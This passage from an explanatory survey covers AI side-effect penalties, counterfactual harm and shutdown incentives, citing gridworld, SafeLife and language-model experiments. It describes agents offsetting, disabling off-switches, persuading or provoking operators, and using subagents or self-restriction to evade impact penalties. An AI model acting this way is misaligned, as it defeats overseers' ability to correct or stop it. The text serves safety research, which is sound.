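**Starting state.** The vase and the sushi both existed at the start, so the agent is penalised if either is missing. An agent that rescues the vase and then stops loses 5 for the missing sushi and ends with 5. If it also takes the sushi from the customer, nothing is missing and it keeps all 10. This baseline therefore makes the agent interfere with events it did not cause.

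With **inaction from the start** as the baseline, the outcome is compared with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In that case neither object would exist, so the rescued vase counts as a difference and incurs a penalty of 5. The agent can avoid this penalty by undoing the rescue. After collecting its reward, it puts the vase back on the belt, and the vase breaks as it would have done anyway. Researchers call this offsetting.

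The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and penalises the difference once. The comparison has to include later outcomes, because the vase is still intact immediately after either choice. Rescuing the vase incurs a penalty of 5, since it would otherwise break. Putting it back incurs another 5, since by then it would be safe if the agent did nothing. Taking the sushi also incurs a penalty of 5.

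| Policy | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction from the present step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue the vase, then stop | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| Rescue the vase and take the sushi | **10** | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue the vase, then put it back | 0 | **10** | 0 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Only the stepwise baseline makes the desired policy the best one here. This result depends on counting gains as well as losses. If only losses counted, all three policies that rescue the vase would score 10 under the baseline of inaction from the start, so the agent would have no reason to put the vase back.

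Stepwise inaction has its own weakness, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrated in 2020. In their example, an agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. From then on, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the baseline includes the breakage and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the door was never opened and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

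Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but a desirable one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore came to recommend inaction from the start as the baseline, and to rely on the task reward to prevent undesirable offsetting. In the belt example, the designer could give a reward of 1 for each of the last ten steps in which the vase is intact, instead of 10 for picking it up. Rescuing the vase and stopping would still earn 10 − 5 = 5, while putting it back would earn nothing.

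Designers also have to decide what doing nothing means. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. An agent measured against that baseline isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it applies only to driving. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein instead defined inaction as the agent never being switched on.

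Chance makes the comparison harder still. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over the vase in 10% of runs. The agent should not interfere with the person in those runs, and should not break the vase in the other 90%. An average over all runs does not distinguish these cases. The agent has to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in this run with the same chance events. Krakovna and colleagues could not see how to implement this outside a simulator.

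### Gridworld experiments

Researchers first tested these penalties between 2018 and 2020 in gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with several deviation measures and gave every agent 10,000 practice runs. They scaled the scores so that the best possible behaviour got 1 and the unsafe behaviour got 0. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. Agents using a discounted reachability penalty with the baseline of inaction from the start put the vase back on its belt and also scored 0. Agents using the stepwise inaction baseline avoided both problems.

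Another gridworld tested whether a penalty can distinguish large effects from small ones. A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it can still move. Neither push allows a return to the exact starting position. A simpler penalty that only checks whether the agent can get back to the baseline state is therefore the same for both, and agents with that penalty pushed the box into the corner. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer route, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

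Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, with 30 random auxiliary goals. Agents that planned ahead, used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses behaved well in all five. Changing one design choice at a time brought back specific failures:

- With the starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person.
- With inaction from the start, it put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt.
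- When only losses counted, it disabled its off-switch.

Under the starting-state baseline, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the off-switch, while Krakovna and colleagues' agents left it alone. Evidently, whether an agent disables the switch depends on other details of the implementation as well as the choice of baseline.

In the future-tasks experiments, the agent took the sushi in every run without a baseline and in no run with one. Krakovna and colleagues also tested agents on a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, in which they had to collect coins. With two boxes, an agent that got a bonus for being able to return to the start still caused two side effects per run, because picking up the first coin made a return impossible anyway. The future-tasks agent caused none. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to approximate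 it caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

### SafeLife

SafeLife is a larger test built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their number of living neighbours. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced it and reported that agents trained on the task reward alone performed well but caused large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. Its agents had to create or remove certain cells near fragile green patterns that did not affect the reward.

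The agent had a single auxiliary goal, which nobody chose by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. To measure side effects, the researchers used the simulator to compare the green patterns at the end of a run with those that would have existed if the game had run undisturbed.

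The table compares these agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy levels | 28% | higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

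Agents with a cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than agents with attainable utility preservation in the second and third tasks, where little changes on its own. In the last task, where cells appear at random, agents with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward.

The results were sensitive to the settings. With a heavier penalty, the agents eventually stopped moving. They did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, although extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain why. When the auxiliary goal was a random function of the screen, side effects fell by 48% in the last task but only slightly in the others. In the main comparison, the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. The experiments show that option-based penalties can work in a large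 and changing environment, but they give little guidance on choosing auxiliary goals for a new one.

### What the penalty protects

These measures express a form of low impact in which the agent should not change what it could do later. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that they protect only the agent's own options. An agent that changes the lock on an office and keeps the only key can do everything it could do before, but its colleagues can no longer get in.

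Turner and colleagues expect wider protection because damage tends to obstruct many goals at once. Paint on a factory floor obstructs every goal that needs a clean floor, including goals the designers forgot to mention. In one of the gridworlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect. That supports the idea for damage to shared objects, but not for harm that doesn't affect the agent's abilities, such as reading someone's private letters. A designer could add auxiliary goals for cases like this, or give more weight to the states that people care about, but each addition brings back part of the list that impact measures were meant to replace.

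The penalty can also discourage an agent from resisting shutdown. An agent that is off can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, hiding from the operators increases the agent's abilities relative to doing nothing. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not apply in this case. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only losses. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, includes a version of attainable utility preservation among five separate objectives.

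In the stop-button example, suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, the task does not affect that goal, and the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the button press. An agent that leaves the operator alone has an 80% chance of staying on. Cutting the wire or talking the operator out of pressing raises this to 100%, a change of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 after scaling. Provoking a press lowers it to 0, a change of 1. With λ = 8, complying still earns 8, while cutting the wire and persuasion each earn 9 − 2 = 7 and provocation earns −1 − 8 = −9. This makes complying the best policy, which the penalty for ignoring a press could not do.

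However, the penalty applies to any action that changes the agent's chance of staying on, whether or not the action is manipulative. For example, it applies to an honest progress report that makes the operator less likely to press the button. A penalty only for manipulation would also have to distinguish honest from manipulative influence.

The result also depends on how many steps ahead the penalty is calculated. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will shut down in two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 for that goal. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the one-step penalty is only 1. If disabling the switch is instead compared with doing nothing at every step,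 which leads to shutdown, the penalty is close to 250. In the experiments, the agent with the one-step penalty disabled the switch.

### Armstrong's subagents

A different objection, from Armstrong, is that these penalties measure the abilities of one agent, and that agent could build another. In the example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, an agent gets its reward when a robot reaches a blue button. Its auxiliary goal is to reach a red button eight moves away, and it is penalised whenever it could get there faster than at the start. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the agent takes a detour of 28 moves.

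The agent can also build a second robot, a subagent, which walks the short route in nine moves. The first agent stays eight moves from the red button, so the penalty remains zero. Building the subagent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns. But the first agent has to give up control of the subagent, because if it could order the subagent onto the red button, its own measured ability would rise and the penalty would apply.

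The stepwise baseline is easier to evade. Its penalty is always zero for an agent that does nothing, so the first agent can do nothing once the subagent is running. Until then, the first agent has to keep its measured abilities constant, which it can do by programming the subagent to wait two turns before acting freely. Some restrictions remain when the baseline is inaction from the start. The subagent can gain the power to press the red button, but it still can't press it without triggering the penalty.

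Armstrong's general point is that an agent can evade the penalty by restricting its own future actions, even without a subagent, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. For example, an agent that locks its own steering can walk straight past the red button, because it can no longer turn towards the button.

An obvious response is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, but Armstrong answered that there is no clear way to say what counts as a subagent. The agent might set a boulder rolling towards the blue button, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have done instead. A commenter added that the penalty cannot distinguish subagents from people, so extending it to other agents might give the agent a reason to hold people back. Another reader thought that building a powerful subagent would change many auxiliary values and so trigger the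 penalty. Armstrong replied that the subagent would be clever enough to keep the first agent's auxiliary values steady while being almost unrestricted otherwise.

Turner proposed using the task reward itself as the auxiliary goal. If a subagent makes the agent better at its task, the penalty should then reflect the improvement. Armstrong found a way around this too. The agent programs the subagent so that, if construction finishes on time, the subagent first holds the agent back for one turn. Continuing to build then has the same expected value as pausing for a turn at every stage, so the penalty is zero. Turner largely accepted that self-imposed restrictions can distort the measure, but expected a better design to solve the problem, as better designs had solved earlier ones.

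The gridworld and SafeLife agents could not build other agents, so their good results do not count against Armstrong's argument. The argument matters most for capable agents that can write and run their own programs.

### Language-model agents

Recent work on language models that use software tools mostly defines side effects by what the user allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change outside the user's authorisation as collateral damage and provides 201 test tasks. Each task has to specify which records the agent may edit and whether it may notify anyone. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies coding agents that complete a harmless request but also, for instance, delete unrelated files. Permissions are easier to list for a database than for a living room. Once they are listed, a designer can find unauthorised changes in the record of what the agent did, so a history-based penalty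 is enough.

Penalties of this kind also have drawbacks. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do each other favours that can harm an absent team. A penalty reduced the share of harmful outcomes among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. In *RLVP* (2026), agents with a penalty and no task reward ended every training run with no successes.

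A closer relative of attainable utility preservation comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. One language model proposes actions and rates their usefulness, and several weaker models, the overseers, score the same actions for concerns such as honesty and harm. The penalty for action a is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is an overseer's score and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λΔ. This has the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty, but qᵢ can be any score. It no longer has to measure what the agent could achieve under another policy.

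After each step, the method also adjusts λ by adding η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the loss on that step, α is the target rate and η is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a step with no loss lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in ten is a violation.

Overman and Bayati tested this in text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical actions. Without the penalty, the model's violation rate in one game was 21.5% and its average reward was 54.0. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9% and the reward to 49.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, about the same as without the penalty.

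An overseer that recognises a dangerous subagent can object to it directly, even if the first agent's abilities stay the same. The protection depends on the overseers' judgment and on having a safe baseline action. The guarantee covers only the average rate of violations over a long run, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes the method less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

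## Counting harm: what would have happened to the patient

Impact measures protect the agent's own options, so they can miss injuries to other people. A designer can instead penalise harm directly, by comparing how a person fared with how they would have fared if the agent had acted differently. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this comparison into a formula in *Counterfactual harm* and argued that no score computed from actual outcomes can replace it.

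### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but they say doctors favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived untreated.

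Counting such patients requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how other variables and chance produce each variable. Here, three independent hidden traits determine what happens to a patient:

- Half of the patients are robust, and survive without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1, which does nothing for them.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2, which kills them.

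The patients who die after treatment 1 are those who are resistant and not robust, and they would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills every allergic patient, including the robust ones, who make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all patients.

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0% | 0% | 10% |

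### The definition

Philosophers call the underlying idea the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. In the formal version, whoever asks about harm also chooses a default action ā for the comparison. If the agent takes action a in context x and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)),

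where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action could have had, Y_ā is the outcome it would have had, and U is the person's utility.

The probability is conditional on the actual outcome because that outcome is evidence about the patient's hidden traits. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and a patient dies after treatment 2. The patient must have been allergic, but was equally likely to be robust or not, so there is a 50% chance that the patient would have lived untreated, and the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as in the table.

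The benefit b has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Any difference between the actual and the default outcome is either a gain or a loss, so

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a].

For treatment 1 this is 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore accepts any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues change this with a harm-penalised utility,

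V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λh(a, x, y),

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent now needs 1 + λ units of extra benefit to accept one unit of extra harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Once the causal model is fixed, h has one value for each combination of action and outcome. In this hospital, a history-based reward that deducts 0.5λ for every death after treatment 2 would produce the same scores. The argument for a counterfactual objective therefore depends on what happens when the environment changes, as it did for modal tasks.

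### Why a fixed score on outcomes can fail

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that maximising the harm-penalised utility with λ above 0 never leads to such an action in any environment.

Their Theorem 3 states that, for an agent that maximises the person's own utility U, the way actions produce outcomes can change so that maximising U permits a strictly harmful action. The theorem requires the utilities of the default action and some other action to overlap, meaning that the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the other. They would not overlap for a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated, but then the choice of whether to treat would not depend on how well the treatment works.

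Theorem 4 extends the result to any objective that averages a function J(a, x, y) of what actually happened, including a reward learned from human feedback. It requires the same overlap between the default action and two others. The theorem still holds if the agent retrains in the new environment, as long as J stays the same.

We can see why with two drugs, A and B. As before, half of the patients survive untreated, and 80% survive with either drug. Whether a patient dies after taking drug B is unrelated to whether they would have survived without it. In environment 1, everyone who dies after taking drug A would have died without it too. In environment 2, everyone who dies after taking drug A would have lived without it.

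| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with drug A | 80% | 80% |
| Survival with drug B | 80% | 80% |
| Expected harm of drug A | 0 | 0.2 |
| Expected harm of drug B | 0.1 | 0.1 |

J depends only on the drug and the outcome, so its average for each drug is the same in both environments. If drug A has the higher average, the agent prescribes it in environment 2, where drug B would save as many patients with half the harm. If drug B has the higher average, the agent makes the opposite mistake in environment 1. If the averages are equal, the objective doesn't prevent either mistake. Retraining doesn't help because the agent sees the same data in both environments.

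The two environments also have the same transition function, since each drug leads to survival with the same probability in both. So neither a modal reward nor a score on trajectory lotteries can distinguish them. Harm depends on *which* patients die, but a transition function specifies only how many die.

Theorem 3 is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that maximises U never gives up any utility and so can take a strictly harmful action only when two actions tie. Theorem 4 is also limited, because its proof restricts the agent's choices, as the example does by leaving out the option of no treatment. If that option were available, an objective that always ranked it first would never be strictly harmful, because the default action has zero harm by definition.

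The comparison with harm-penalised utility is also uneven, because that objective is safe in both environments only if somebody gives the agent the correct causal model for each. The agent cannot learn the difference from survival data either.

### An investment and a drug dose

A financial example shows how harm aversion differs from caution. Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever happens, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80.

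An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant subtracts λ times the variance from the expected return. With λ = 0.003, it scores the best multiple at 83, and the trade and cancelling at 80 each. With λ = 0.004, the scores are 62.5, 70 and 80 respectively. No value of λ makes the trade the best option, although the trade always leaves Alice better off. The variance includes ordinary market fluctuations, so the assistant will cancel the investment to avoid risks that it did not create.

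A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. The trade causes no harm, and the assistant chooses it if its harm aversion, λ, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, because the average gain of $1,900 outweighs the average harm of about $158 even after the harm is multiplied by λ. An assistant with a λ of 10, which sounds cautious, would still take the gamble.

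Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trial data. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, and the default action is a dose of zero. The average improvement is largest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A dose that reduces the treatment effect by 2% cuts the expected harm by 90%, and one that reduces the effect by 0.2% cuts the harm by half.

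These percentages are of a very small quantity: with the published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. This is why λ has to be so large to change the dose noticeably. The calculation also assumes that the model's random terms describe how the same patient would respond to different doses, which can't be checked in a trial that gives each patient one dose.

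### The dispute over causes and defaults

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to relying on what would have happened otherwise. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so a simple comparison of outcomes implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

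Under their alternative definition, an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of utility.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation can hold some facts as they actually were while changing the event. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him. The default utility separates harm from a failure to benefit. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect one, but not in a country where they don't.

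This definition gives different numbers for the two treatments. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, take a cure as the default because effective treatments exist. By that default, treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of patients die after it and treatment 2 would have cured 80% of them.

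Beckers and colleagues reject "no treatment" as the default because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody. This is a strong objection to minimising harm alone, but a weaker one to harm-penalised utility, which also counts benefits. Treating nobody scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treating nobody scores higher only if λ is above 3.

In reply, Richens and colleagues argue that the default is only a point of comparison, and that different questions need different defaults. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the natural default is treatment 1, so giving nothing can count as harm. For cases like Batman's, they use a path-specific version of their formula, which leaves out some of the action's effects. Beckers and colleagues answer that choosing the paths gives modellers too much freedom to get the result they want.

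The causal definition also has counterexamples. In one from Richens and colleagues, an officer does not rescue a drowning soldier. One sharpshooter kills the soldier because nobody attempts a rescue, and a second would have killed him if somebody had, so the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition counts the officer's inaction as harm.

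Both definitions require the designer to make a judgment. Richens and colleagues' definition requires a default action and sometimes a choice of paths, while Beckers and colleagues' requires a default utility and a list of alternatives. The list matters in Beckers and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer can say the only alternative was the worse crash. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. Whether the car should have protected Bob this way therefore depends partly on which options its designers ought to have given it.

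### Rankings that go in a circle

A newer objection is that minimising harm can lead to inconsistent choices. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give a tuberculosis example with six possible outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest |
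| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

At least half of the patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

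The circle depends on changing the default at each comparison and on counting patients without weighing how much each gains or loses. Harm-penalised utility with a single fixed default gives each treatment one number, so it cannot produce a circle. Sawant and Stensrud would instead call a treatment harmful only if it lowers expected utility compared with the standard treatment. Their rule is consistent and easier to apply to trial data, but it does not distinguish between treatments 1 and 2.

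Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil raised a different problem using Russian roulette. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose a score gives 1 point when choosing the deadlier gun saves a player whom the safer one would have killed, and half a point when choosing the safer gun saves a player whom the deadlier one would have killed. If the two guns' results are independent, choosing the deadlier gun scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 on average and choosing the safer one scores 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42, so maximizing the average score means choosing the deadlier gun.

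Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply with a case that uses the same numbers, but in which choosing the higher risk can be reasonable. A judge can release a defendant, with a 1/6 chance of rearrest, or impose bail, with a 1/7 chance. The judge might reasonably think it worse to cause a rearrest by intervening than to fail to prevent one, and so choose release. They prove that such preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms if each outcome includes what would have happened under the other decisions. The preferences can violate the axioms if outcomes include only what actually happened.

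This answers the charge of incoherence the same way that adding a note about the ferry to the history did in the island example, and it leaves the same practical difficulty.

### What outcome data leave open

A trial never shows how the same patient fares both with and without a treatment, but the share of patients harmed cannot exceed either the share who would survive untreated or the share who die when treated. Richens and colleagues suggest using the smaller of these as an upper limit when nobody knows the causal model. This prevents the agent from underestimating harm, but the limit is 20% for both treatment 1 and treatment 2, because 50% of patients would survive untreated and 20% die under either treatment. An agent relying on the limit could not distinguish the two treatments by harm, which the definition was meant to do. Distinguishing them would require other evidence, such as post-mortems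 showing that treatment 2 causes fatal allergic reactions.

Some counterfactual penalties are easier to estimate. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) considers a judge who wants to avoid both crimes and needless detention. Data cannot determine the average penalty for crimes that a stricter decision would have prevented, because that penalty depends on how the same person would behave under two different decisions. But data on released defendants can help estimate the penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released, since it depends only on what would happen after release. Koch and colleagues call a score additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of a single decision. Data can determine the average of an additive score, but if the score uses the same weights for treatments 1 and 2, it also ranks the two treatments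 equally.

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to learning agents despite the difficulty. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate at each time step as the share of people in a given state who would do worse under an action that is better on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an outside observer can only approximately infer from an AI's behaviour how much harm the AI believes its decisions cause.

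### Ignoring gains from changed opinions

Path-specific objectives use a similar comparison for a different purpose. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start with what they call "delicate" things, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political opinions. A designer may not want to decide which opinions users should have, but may still want a recommender system to have no incentive to change them.

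The method gives an action credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part of the environment. If Z is the user's opinions and ā is a default action, the score for action a is

E[U(a, Z_ā)],

where Z_ā is what the opinions would have been after the default action. In causal notation, the designer evaluates the action under the intervention do(Z = Z_ā).

Suppose a recommender can show a user balanced news, which the user clicks on with probability 0.5 each day. It can also show outrage, which the user clicks on with probability 0.4 on the first day. The outrage changes the user's opinions, and the probability rises to 0.9 on the second day. Over two days, outrage earns 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 clicks on average and balanced news earns 1. The path-specific score for outrage uses the opinions the user would have had without the outrage, so it is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. By this score, balanced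 news is better.

The same method would remove the reward for persuasion in the stop-button example. If the operator's decision to press is delicate, the designer calculates the score as if the operator still presses 20% of the time, whatever the agent says. Persuasion then earns 8 − 1 = 7, while complying earns 8. Cutting the wire still earns 9 because it works without changing the operator's decision, so the designer would also need the earlier penalty for ignoring a press.

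Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation in which recommender systems chose among ten types of article for ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. Three versions of the method reduced the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. One version held preferences at their starting values when scoring a system, and another used the preferences that would have resulted from random recommendations. None of the three added more than 15% to the training time.

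However, preferences still changed, even when the recommendations were entirely random. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to change opinions but does not penalise changes that happen as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if opinions are stable, meaning that they are unlikely to change for the worse unless something deliberately pushes them. Farquhar and colleagues think this is plausible for political views, which already withstand pressure from many directions, but they see no general way to prove it.

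The scores are also hard to estimate. If effects last more than one time step, experiments alone cannot determine the scores, and the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions about causes. Holding opinions at their starting values avoids some of this work, but is less accurate the more those opinions would have changed anyway.

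## Paying the agent for what shutdown costs it

In the stop-button example, an agent that finishes its task earns 10 and a stopped agent earns 0. The designer can close that gap by rewarding the agent for stopping on request, instead of penalising each form of interference.

### A payment of the right size

Suppose the agent receives r if the operator presses the button and the agent stops. Nothing else changes from the original example, so there is no penalty for ignoring a press.

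| Policy | Expected reward | r = 4 | r = 10 | r = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 8 + 0.2r | 8.8 | **10** | 10.4 |
| Cut the wire | 9 | **9** | 9 | 9 |
| Talk the operator out of pressing | 9 | **9** | 9 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | r − 1 | 3 | 9 | **11** |

Complying beats both cutting the wire and persuasion if 8 + 0.2r > 9, so the payment r must be above 5. It beats provoking a press if 8 + 0.2r > r − 1, so r must also be below 11.25. The agent avoids shutdown if the payment is below this range and seeks shutdown if it is above.

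The width of this range depends on how much reward the agent loses by interfering. If it loses k instead of 1 for each form of interference, r must lie between 10 − 5k and 10 + 1.25k. With k = 0.1, the range is 9.5 to 10.125. As k approaches 0, the range shrinks to r = 10, and at k = 0 all four policies tie. A capable agent may lose very little by using persuasion, in which case its designer would have to know the value of the task almost exactly.

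Like the earlier penalty, this payment is history-based, but it makes complying the best policy only when the task is worth about 10. If r stays at 10 and the task is worth 20, complying earns 18 and persuasion earns 19. If the task is worth only 4, complying earns 5.2 and provoking a press earns 9.

### Letting the agent work out the payment

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposes an early way to avoid this tuning. In its example, a person holds a detonator, ready to blow up an AI if it turns against humanity. If the AI expects the explosion to lower its utility, it has a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong shifts the AI's utility in worlds where a chosen event happens, such as a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives, so that the AI expects the same utility whether or not the event happens. Doing this doesn't require understanding the rest of the AI's goals.

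Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. Their agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o that shows whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action a₂. Its utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores this whole short history. The programmers start with a function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a function U_S that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a U that meets five requirements:

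- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to cause one.
- It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that if U_S assigns a fixed utility to shutting down, a low enough value makes the agent prevent presses and a high enough value makes it cause them. They give the lower threshold as v − pχ/δ, where v is the utility of an unpressed run after the agent has interfered, χ is the utility lost by interfering, p is the probability of no press if the agent leaves the operator alone, and δ is how much interfering raises that probability. For persuasion in the stop-button example, the threshold is 9 − 0.8 × 1/0.2 = 5, as before.

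An agent that wants shutdown too much might deliberately cause damage so that people shut it down. Some philosophers would accept that risk. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends building AIs whose goal is to be shut down, partly because one that escaped human control would then switch itself off, and argues that the risk of such manipulation is less serious than it looks.

Soares and colleagues instead add a correction term f(a₁) to the utility of a run in which someone presses:

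U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses, and U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected after the same first action if the button had not been pressed. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Since f does not depend on a₂, it cannot change which second action is best, so an agent that sees a press still shuts down. On average, the agent gets E[U_N | no press; a₁] whether or not the button is pressed.

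In the stop-button example, U_S is 0 for a stopped agent, so f is 10 after complying. This is the value of r that works however easy interference becomes. Persuasion, cutting the wire and provoking a press are each worth 9, assuming provocation has a tiny chance of failing. If the task is worth 20, f rises to 20 without the designer adjusting it.

U depends only on events in the actual history, but the size of f is an expectation about what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button. For a single known environment, a designer could work out f for each first action and write the numbers into an ordinary history-based reward, but those numbers would be wrong in another environment. In this respect the correction is like Skalse and Abate's modal rewards.

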